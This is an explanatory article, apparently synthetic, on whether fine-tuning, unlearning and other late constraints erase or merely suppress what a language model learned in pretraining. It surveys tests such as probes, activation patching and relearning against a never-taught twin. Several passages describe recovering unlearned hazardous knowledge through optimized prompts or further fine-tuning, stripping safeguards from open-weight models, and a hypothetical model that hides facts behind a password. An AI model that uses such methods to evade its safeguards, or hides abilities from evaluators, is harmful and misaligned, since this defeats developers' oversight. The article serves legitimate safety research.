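# Can constraints added after pretraining remove what a language model has already learned?

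## What it would mean to undo something a model has learned

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Any further training is called fine-tuning, or post-training, and teaches the model to imitate chosen examples or uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often decide to restrict the model only after pretraining. They may hold some of its weights fixed, add a penalty to the training objective, remove a component, or train it not to answer certain questions. Such a restriction, on weights, gradients, activations or architecture, is a late constraint, because the network has already learned a great deal when it is applied. The earlier learning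 may then disappear. It may also stay in the weights without showing in ordinary outputs, or keep affecting outputs exactly as before while the constraint blocks only new learning.

### Weights, activations and the gradient step

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "weight" to mean the strength of one connection between them. Weights persist from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the units produce while the network processes a particular text, so they change with every input. Whatever a model has learned must therefore be stored in its weights, though it appears only in activations and outputs.

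Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the stream after any layer as the input plus everything the layers so far have added. The additions come from attention heads, which move information between token positions, and from small feed-forward networks (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Because the layers' results are added together, a constraint introduced after pretraining can make a late layer cancel what an early layer wrote without changing the early layer.

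Training adjusts the weights by repeating one step. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. In pretraining it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient g states, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The weight then moves a short way in the opposite direction:

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg

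Here w(t) is the weight after t steps and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. With w(t) = 0.800, g = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the new weight is 0.795. Practical optimizers rescale g and average it over recent steps, but the principle is the same. Under the plain rule, a weight whose gradient is zero does not change. The rule also takes no account of what a weight already does, except to the extent that the current loss depends on it.

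Pretraining repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning applies it to different data, with a different loss, for a much shorter time. Its steps are usually smaller too. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, put the usual fine-tuning learning rate one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average.

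### A computation inside the network

To judge whether training has undone a computation, we need some idea of what a computation in a network is. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of weights and activations that together carry out an identifiable function. The induction head is one of the best understood circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair makes "sat" more probable as the next word. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the head in the later layer uses this information to attend to "sat" and raise its probability.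 *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" at first share no information.

Ordinary attention heads acquire this copying ability in standard training. Olsson and colleagues found that it forms abruptly, early in pretraining, in models of every size with more than one layer. It also works on random sequences of tokens, so it cannot be a stored table of word pairs. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, with causal evidence in small models and mainly correlational evidence in large ones. That larger claim now looks doubtful for some tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, learning from a few examples suffered more from deleting function-vector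 heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, than from deleting induction heads. The narrower claim that induction heads copy is secure, however, and this copying can serve as an example here because it is simple to measure.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of N = 1,000 tokens twice over. The induction score of a head is the average attention that a token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its first occurrence:

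I = (1/(N−1)) Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. They compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The mean score went from 0.34 to 0.31 in Llama, from 0.54 to 0.50 in Mistral and from 0.45 to 0.48 in Gemma, and stayed at 0.26 in Qwen. Deletion showed that the high-scoring heads matter. In the tuned Qwen model, the probability of the token that had followed the repeated one was 0.0042 with one such head deleted and 0.0002 with a hundred deleted, while deleting random heads raised this probability in nearly every model. Instruction tuning does not aim at induction heads, so these figures are a baseline and no test of a constraint: ordinary fine-tuning left the average of this computation about where pretraining had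 put it.

### Ability and behavior

Mistral's output nonetheless changed, although the mean induction score barely did. When a token from a random list appeared again, the base model gave its highest probability to repeating that token, while the tuned model gave it to the token that had come next in the list. A behavior is what a model does on given inputs, while an ability is what its weights can support, whether or not the outputs show it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, draws a similar distinction between a system's capabilities and its propensity to use them.

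Jain and colleagues say that a model has a capability if a simple linear readout of one of its layers, not necessarily the last, gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain. Their example is an 8-bit adder, which can add, but only numbers of up to 8 bits. This definition is broad, because under it a model can have a capability even if no later part of the network uses the answer. It explains why, as Barez and colleagues point out, tests of behavior can confirm that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, however often it refuses.

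### Removal, suppression and prevention

Suppose a model learns 1,000 facts about chemical reactions in pretraining. A twin has the same architecture and is pretrained on the same corpus, minus every passage containing those facts. The twin needs 500 steps of training on a chemistry text before it answers well. The developers apply a late constraint to the original model, then train it on the same chemistry text.

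*Removal* means that the computation is gone. The model fails on the 1,000 facts and, like the twin, needs about 500 steps to learn them again. The comparison with the twin is essential because a capable model learns chemistry quickly even if it was never trained on any, so a short relearning time alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there.

*Suppression* means that the computation remains in the weights but no longer shows in ordinary outputs. The model fails on the same questions as completely as if the computation had been removed, but 20 steps of training, perhaps on only a tenth of the facts, bring the answers back.

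*Prevention* means that the constraint stops new computations from forming and leaves existing ones unchanged. The model still answers all 1,000 questions but can no longer learn the 200 new facts in the next batch of training data. This is a failure for a developer who wanted to remove the original facts, although a test on the 200 new facts would look like a success.

A model's internal representation of what it learned can also be weakened, a result that the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places between suppressing behavior and true forgetting. The literature also uses terms such as "removal" in other senses. For Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, removal concerns the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. They warn that even a model retrained without some material may produce outputs that resemble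 it, because models generalize. The twin might work out a few of the 1,000 reactions from general chemistry, and removal would not require the constrained model to do worse than the twin.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for one guarantee: after a set F is deleted from the training data D, the model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F. They note that many requests to forget don't specify such a set. A request to forget how to make bombs could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry, so someone has to decide what to include. Their definition also leaves open the important question of whether the two models must be similar in their parameters or in their behavior.

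In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But in 500 steps of training on Korean text, it regained the language significantly faster than the oracle learned it. A network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Since these two networks had the same target but different starting weights, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what pretraining had left in its weights, which means that matching the oracle had suppressed its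 Korean rather than removed it.

### Why persistence is the default expectation

Suppose developers fine-tune the chemistry model with a loss that falls whenever it declines a chemistry question. The loss depends only on outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same refusals, including some that erase the facts and others that keep them but override them in a later layer. Erasing the facts takes coordinated changes to many weights. Some of those weights serve other purposes, so changing them tends to raise the loss on any ordinary tasks in the training data. Overriding the facts takes only a small change near the output. Once the model refuses reliably, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and further training has little effect on any facts that remain.

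Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a toy network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reconstructing one of them, B. When B alone is present with magnitude m, its output is ReLU(qm + b). Here q is how strongly B drives its own output, b is a constant called the bias, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If q is 1 and m is at most 1, a bias of −1 makes the output zero without changing q. In 30 such models with the compressing weights frozen, a score for telling inputs with B from inputs without it fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.820.

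Freezing the compressing weights preserves the representation by construction, as Samanta and colleagues note. When they let these weights learn at the same rate as the rest, the internal signal for B shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023 and the old bias recovered nothing (0.501), though more flexible predictors still detected some trace of B. Training on the other 15 outputs could weaken B even with no loss on B's own output, since all the features compete for four dimensions. A large language model may have more room for features and so less of this competition, but the toy case shows that a learned representation does not always persist.

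Evidence from larger networks mostly suggests that earlier learning persists. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most of them changed the final decision but left the features in the middle layers recoverable. Jain and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning minimally transforms an old capability, deletes it, or amplifies a different one. In small models, they mostly found a thin "wrapper" over a capability that was still there.

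However, training won't necessarily find the solution that changes the model least. Gradient descent updates all the trainable weights at once, including those in the early layers, rather than choosing among finished solutions. How much the early layers change depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the other data in the mixture. Persistence is therefore a hypothesis, which can be tested by checking whether the model relearns faster than its twin after the constraint is added.

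### The kinds of constraint, and who needs the answer

Late constraints differ in where they enter the gradient step. Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed for the rest of training. A gradient mask sets the update of chosen weights to zero for some or all training examples, so that only the other weights learn from those examples. A regularizer adds a term to the loss that penalizes some property of the weights, activations or outputs. Ablation deletes or zeroes a part of the network, such as a neuron or a normalization layer, often followed by further training to repair the damage. Unlearning is training meant to make the model lose specified knowledge and keep the rest. Training against a behavior penalizes unwanted outputs or rewards better ones, and much safety training takes this form.

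Removing knowledge rather than suppressing it matters most when developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that its safeguards are easier to strip out than those of a hosted model. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best unlearning methods designed to resist such tampering withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

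Suppression is sometimes enough for a company that keeps its weights private. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* rates it as a defense against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts. The company still needs its safety training to survive its own later fine-tuning, and it needs its tests to have elicited the behavior, which is hard to confirm for a backdoor that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A team that changes the architecture late, for example by deleting a component to make the model easier to analyze, is similarly uncertain whether the component's function is gone or whether the repair training rebuilt it elsewhere in the network.

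## How to test whether a computation is gone or only hidden

A developer can use six main tests to check whether a late constraint has removed an ability, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort, roughly in this order. The first two are asking the model ordinary questions and trying harder prompts. The next two are reading the network's activations and copying activations from one model into another. The last two are further training on unrelated data and then on part of the material the model should have lost. If the ability comes back in any test that did not itself supply the answers, the constraint only suppressed it. If it doesn't come back, removal is one of several possible explanations, so the next test is worth running.

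Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tried several of these tests on models with known contents. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 invented people, and picked 48 of these people for the models to forget. A "present" model kept all the facts. An "absent" model started from the same base and never saw the 48. A "suppressed" model learned all the facts and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen. Those layers' computations are unchanged, so the facts are still in them, although the model no longer gives the answers. If a test gives the same result for the suppressed and absent models, that result is not evidence that the facts were removed.

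Kaleem compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other. A value of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the two models, and a value near 0 or 1 means it separates them almost completely.

### Ordinary questions and harder prompts

Ordinary behavioral evaluation measures what an ordinary user will see by asking the model the same questions before and after the constraint is added. On the training questions and paraphrases of them, Kaleem's suppressed models had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58 against the absent model, so this test would have counted the facts as removed even if the model still had all of them.

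A low score can also come from general damage. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a model that answers "at at." when asked how fans can contact a certain person. The model leaks nothing, but only because it can no longer write a sentence. The evaluation therefore needs questions that the model should still be able to answer. Kaleem compared models only at checkpoints where they kept at least 80% of their accuracy on the other people's cities and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Measurement errors can also look like forgetting. Kaleem's earlier code padded short prompts incorrectly, so a GPT-2 that knew all 48 facts scored 0.38 instead of 1.0.

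The answer format also affects the result. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two unlearned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that produced the right answer, and counted a success if it was short enough. When the answer was a letter, both unlearned versions succeeded slightly less often than the original. When the model had to write the answer out, one of them tended to succeed more often than the original. A developer who tested only letter answers would have reported a modest reduction in hazardous knowledge and missed what the model could still write out.

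If output probabilities are available, an easy additional test is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that from a model that never learned it. In Kaleem's GPT-2 experiments, the absent model gave the correct city a mean log-probability of −9.0, while the two suppressed models gave it −46 and −28. Never having learned where somebody was born wouldn't explain values that low. Every unlearned model in the study gave the correct answer an unusually low probability, though part of the drop was general damage, since one unlearning method also lowered the probability of the answers for people whom no model had ever learned about. The comparison shows that training pushed against the answer, but not that the fact survives, and a deliberate cheat can defeat it. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), lowering the score of the forgotten answer by a fixed amount was enough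 to pass a full set of output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases.

The next test is to use harder prompts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that adding five worked examples to the prompt, or simply rewording the question, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. When the prompt included the opening of the answer ("The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City..."), the model supplied the forgotten name about nine times in ten, so unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answer rather than the name.

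A prompt can also raise a model's score by supplying the answers. One standard attack uses automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that raises accuracy on questions about the unlearned material. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and that getting 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions right takes only about 1,430. They then overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the test questions and optimized a string on that copy. The string raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not been through unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Short, natural prompts that contain no strings found by search are safer evidence. It is also safer to check whether the gain remains when the answer format changes. With one optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answers.

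*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That standard may be enough for a hosted model, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone.

### Reading activations and moving them between models

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from a model's activations. Kaleem tested probes on people who were not in the probes' training data, so they could not predict birth cities by memorizing names. They had to rely on a direction in the activations that represents a city, such as Paris, regardless of the person. At the last layer, these probes separated the suppressed models from the absent one with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, while behavioral questions had failed to separate them.

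Probes can still mislead in two ways. A probe may find information that the model carries but never uses, because training the probe doesn't test whether later layers depend on the same direction. It may also respond to the wording of the question. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) warns that such internal measures mix factual knowledge with the syntax of the prompt. Running the same probe on a model that was never taught the information gives a baseline for the effect of wording. To test whether the model can use the information, the researcher has to intervene in the network. Jain and colleagues deleted a few weights or neurons from fine-tuned models, after which the models could use the pretrained ability again. This is much better evidence that the ability was intact and usable than a probe result would be.

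A probe can also miss a fact that the model still stores, which is the more dangerous error for a developer who hopes to have removed it. A probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and a fact can remain in the weights even if that prompt no longer retrieves it. Two common unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, lowered the scores of Kaleem's probes to roughly the level of the absent model, but the models treated with these methods still relearned the facts faster than the absent model learned them.

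Activation patching tests whether activations cause an output. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A researcher runs a model on a source prompt, saves the activation at one layer and token, and inserts it at the corresponding place while the model processes another prompt. If the output changes to the source prompt's answer, the activation carried the relevant information. A restoration score measures how far the output moved.

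The same operation works between two models. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about 200 fictitious authors and another copy on the same data with 5% left out. On the missing facts, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably because many words in an answer are easy to guess. When the researchers replaced one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from the first copy, it predicted all of the answer tokens. The second copy had never learned these facts, so the extra information must have come from the vector. A developer could likewise copy a vector from a constrained model into one that never learned the answer, to test whether the constrained model's activations still contain it.

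Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, instead used the original model, which knows the facts, as the recipient. They measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the activations at one layer come from another model:

erasure at a layer = (drop with treated activations) / (drop with never-taught activations)

They limited the ratio to between 0 and 1 and averaged it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the never-taught activations did more harm. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the treated model had learned to reply that it didn't know. At layer 13, never-taught activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and treated activations lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still there. The logit lens, a popular shortcut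 that applies the model's final readout to earlier layers, gave 0.801 on the same example, which would have suggested that the fact was largely gone. Unlearning had changed the activations so that the final readout could no longer decode them, but the later layers of the original model could.

A recipient model that has already learned the fact may supply it from the rest of the prompt. This is probably why, in the "historical fiction" example, even activations from a model never taught the fact made almost no difference in layers 0 to 4. Without that baseline, the treated model's activations in those layers would have seemed to contain the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo tested 20 measures on 30 models that had learned a set of facts and 30 that had not, and their own measure separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 0.971. If no never-taught model exists, their method can still rank treated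 models against each other (the rank correlation with the full score was 0.994 over 150 models), but it can't show whether enough has been erased from even the best of them.

Representation drift, another internal measure, is the distance that activations move on the same inputs as training continues. It is easy to compute, but it is weak evidence of whether the activations still carry a fact. Kaleem tested a rule that accepted forgetting as specific to the target facts if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for unrelated people. In GPT-2, the rule rejected a mathematical procedure that provably erases all linear information about the city. In Qwen3, it accepted a suppressed model whose lower 27 layers had not changed.

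### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Further training can restore an ability that no prompt brings out, because it changes the weights that suppress the ability. The developer should first train on data that doesn't contain the missing material. If the ability returns, the model cannot have learned it from that data, and future users who train the model further could restore it by accident.

Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all of the original performance in this way. *BLUR* (2025) reports that recovery was larger when the training text was closely related to the forgotten subject, but that even Lorem Ipsum filler helped a little. The clearest demonstration comes from small image classifiers, which are practical to retrain from scratch as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made such models unlearn a set of unusual pictures, such as atypical airplanes,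 and accuracy on these pictures fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining training data then raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A control model trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

Siddiqui and colleagues found no such contrast with typical pictures, because the model that was never taught them could classify them too. A test has to use material that the model could not work out from everything else it knows.

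### Why relearning needs a never-taught control

The strongest test is to fine-tune the model on some of the removed material, but this test is also the easiest to misread, because any capable model learns from what it trains on. Feng and colleagues gave an example with Phi-1.5, a language model that predates the set of fictitious authors they used. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, then tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people, evidently because the questions shared patterns that helped it guess. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model, and had no control, would have concluded that the knowledge was still there.

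Consider again the chemistry model and its twin. The developers write a four-choice question for each of the 1,000 facts. They fine-tune the original model, the treated model and the twin on the same 800 questions, and test all three on the other 200. These invented figures show the percentage of correct answers on the 200 questions:

| Training steps | Original | Treated | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
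| 0 | 90 | 27 | 26 |
| 20 | 91 | 62 | 29 |
| 100 | 91 | 81 | 31 |
| 500 | 90 | 84 | 32 |

Before training, the treated model looks like the twin. After 20 steps it is 33 points ahead, and by the end it has closed about 90% of the gap between the twin and the original: (84 − 32) / (90 − 32). This means the computation was suppressed. The twin's six-point gain is how much the training itself teaches, perhaps by making the question format familiar. If the treated model's curve had followed the twin's and ended at 33, the result would have been consistent with removal. If the twin had also climbed to 84, the test would have been inconclusive, because the 800 training questions would have been enough to work out the answers to the other 200.

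Training a true twin is hard even for those who can afford it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports an attempt to keep certain facts out of a model's Persian training text. When the researchers deleted only sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, the model scored 39.9 on a set of hard questions in Persian. When they deleted every mention of the subject, it scored 25.8. Even a perfect twin will infer some of the missing facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) separates these from the facts that the twin gets wrong, which are the only ones useful for the test.

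A model that relearns more slowly than its twin is also hard to interpret. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators and found that every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces. The results for faces suggest suppression. The results for digits may mean removal, but they could equally come from damage that makes a model slow to learn anything. The developer can check how quickly each model learns unrelated new facts to distinguish removal from damage.

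### Training on some facts and testing on others

The design with separate training and test facts comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Under the paper's strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. For example, if a model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, its weights must contain no clue to which year is correct. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them (T), and measure its accuracy on the rest (V). Retraining on T should undo a general habit of withholding answers, but it cannot teach the model the facts in V.

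Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from widely separated subjects, a version of WMDP from which they had filtered overlapping questions, and random birth years for invented people. Llama 3 8B knew the first three from pretraining and learned the birth years in an extra round of fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with a different test part. Unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed merely by disrupting one format. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result, as an attacker would. Their measure was

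recovery rate = (treated model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In tests of one method on the historical years, retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the unlearned facts after stronger unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material to 25%, which is chance level.

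For the birth years, recovery was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. The rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so 35% is close to nothing. If the original model scores 90%, a model that guesses among four options already has a recovery rate of 28%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birth years, and its best accuracy was 31.2%, so the facts were independent of one another. In an earlier version of the experiment, some names had appeared twice with different years, and the information had seemed recoverable. Roger notes the correction in his post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, and warns that facts added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. One commenter suggested that the birth years were easy to remove because they were random, so the model memorized each in isolation and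 retraining on some could not revive others. Roger replied that exact historical years seem nearly as isolated, yet retraining recovered them. The experiments by Kaleem and by Lee, Kim and Jo also relied on facts added by fine-tuning, so their figures may overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove pretrained knowledge.

Later work has mostly improved the controls. Siddiqui and colleagues retrained models on 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, tested them on held-out forgotten pictures, and compared the results with those of a model trained from scratch. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and, in a separate run, on people no model had known, then compared the gains on the other half. The second run shows how much of the gain comes from practice with the format, which is useful when training a comparison model from scratch is too expensive. Feng and colleagues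 propose that researchers who publish such a test also report how much information it could have added to the model.

### The share of the drop that survives

Many researchers report only a score before and after further training, and these are difficult to compare when the treated models started from different levels. The kept share puts them on one scale:

kept share = (original − after further training) / (original − before further training)

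Suppose the original model answers 80% of the questions, and the treated model answers 30% at first and 70% after further training. The kept share, which is the fraction of the drop that remains after that training, is (80 − 70) / (80 − 30) = 0.2. A value of 1 means the whole drop remains, and 0 means the model is back at its original score. The twin is needed for comparison here too. If the same training raises its score from 30% to 40%, its kept share is 0.8, which is the value we should expect from a complete removal. The measure is unreliable when the initial drop is only a few points, because small errors then change it a lot.

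The kept share can vary widely, as results from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) show. The original model scored 83.2% on the biology part of WMDP. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model treated with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, a kept share of 0.13. A model from which the researchers had deleted specially trained components rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, a kept share of 0.80.

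### When nothing comes back

A model may still contain hidden knowledge and pass the held-out test. Deeb and Roger note that retraining on T might not help with V if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. They tried to create a difficult case by teaching birth years to the first half of the layers and training only the second half to withhold some of those years while still giving the others. Accuracy on the withheld years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This result is encouraging, although all the hiding took place in the same half of the network.

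A constraint might also make the model resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger broke one method designed to do this by searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths, and a developer should do the same before taking a flat curve as evidence that the information is gone. Roger describes a worse possibility, in which a model outputs the facts only when given a password and resists every attempt to elicit them through training. The test would then miss information that is still in the weights.

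The opposite objection is that fast relearning may not prove that the information survived. One reader of Roger's post imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model and leaving a hole of the right shape, which a little fine-tuning could fill. Roger answered that if the hole makes the facts that easy to reconstruct, someone misusing the model could probably extract them too. This seems right when the goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from people who can train the model.

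Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger note that their design doesn't suit an ability such as coding, which is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other. The copying done by induction heads is also hard to divide, because a model that practices on some random sequences will get better at all of them. For these abilities the developer has to compare the treated model's whole learning curve with the twin's, and can use patching or deletion to check whether the old circuit is producing the behavior.

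## What ordinary fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve a skill, such as conversation or mathematics, and weaken its old abilities only as a side effect. The size of that side effect is the baseline for judging a constraint added after pretraining. If plain fine-tuning on the same data would have weakened an old computation just as much, the weakening should not be attributed to the constraint.

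### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain and colleagues measured this side effect in small models whose abilities they could specify in advance. They trained some on strings from an artificial grammar and built others with Tracr, a library that compiles a program into transformer weights. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b.

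In a fixed share of the fine-tuning strings (none, 50%, 80% or all), b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could count a could use a shortcut to count b by adding one. The models also differed in how much they had practiced counting b during pretraining, where 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting questions concerned b. A model with almost no practice counting b had little to build on except its ability to count a.

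When such a model was trained on data full of the shortcut, its accuracy at counting a's quickly collapsed, and the ability seemed to be gone. Jain and colleagues then looked for the neurons whose deletion would most improve the counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. Deleting so few neurons could hardly have built a counting circuit from nothing, so the old circuit must have survived, with a few neurons converting its result. If f(x) is the number of a's in the string x, the fine-tuned model was computing g(f(x)), where g adds one. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. Linear probes could still recover the count of a's from the residual stream, which supports this explanation.

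The researchers also trained the fine-tuned models to count a again. Their control had learned to count b in pretraining but never a. Models with more practice at b recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and models with almost none took about 3,000. The control needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. Jain and colleagues summarize this as revival after "only a few gradient steps", which understates how long the slower models took. For the slower models, needing 3,000 steps instead of 4,500 would be modest evidence by itself, but the deletion result makes the case convincing.

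They repeated the test on language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple English stories. The models learned to write stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and fine-tuning then taught them to leave twists out. With one of three fine-tuning recipes, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists:

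| Training steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

We should expect this early lead from suppression. The percentages are noisy (under another recipe the share went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%), but the training loss showed the same pattern. In the fine-tuned models, it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

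### When fine-tuning goes deeper

The wrapper result depends on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at 1% and 10% of the average pretraining rate. In the grammar models, probes became less accurate on the old count only at the higher rate, and only when the model had almost no practice with b. In the TinyStories models, no recipe removed a meaningful amount of information about twists at the lower rate, and the trend was similar but weaker at the higher rate.

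The relation between the old task and the new one also matters, though its effect is less clear-cut. In the compiled models, the attention patterns show directly which letter the circuit is using. Before fine-tuning, every token attended to the a's. At the lower learning rate, this stayed true on all the fine-tuning data. At the higher rate, the pattern changed only when the data contained no shortcut, so that counting a's didn't help the model count b's. Fine-tuning seems more likely to preserve an old computation when the new task can use it, even crudely.

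This fits earlier work on larger models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Prakash and colleagues (2024), for the view that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers and enhances existing circuits. More recently, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also found some rewiring. It treats a circuit as a graph whose edges are connections between components, and scores each edge by its estimated influence on the model's predictions. Fine-tuning added and deleted edges mainly in the middle layers, and added components mainly in the middle and later layers. The shallow layers barely changed. However, the analysis keeps only edges that score above the 95th percentile, so a "deleted" edge has dropped out of the top 5% but may still work,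 with less influence on this task.

### How to measure representation drift

Tracing circuits is laborious, so many researchers measure representation drift instead. Let the matrices X and Y hold one layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The plain distance between X and Y can be large even when the activations have only been rotated, a change that later layers could fully compensate for.

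Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this problem by comparing the relations between inputs. After subtracting from each column its own mean, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, even if fine-tuning has rotated the whole arrangement or scaled it up.

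Computing CKA separately for each layer shows how similarity varies with depth. A change that an early layer writes into the residual stream is also present in the activations of all later layers, including those whose weights have not changed. The depth at which similarity first falls is therefore more informative than the depth at which it is lowest.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses such a measure to classify forgetting. If the distance between old and new representations exceeds a threshold, the forgetting is true. If the distance is below the threshold but the output layer no longer matches the representations, the forgetting is spurious, and a little targeted training can reverse it. Two invented examples show how this kind of rule can fail.

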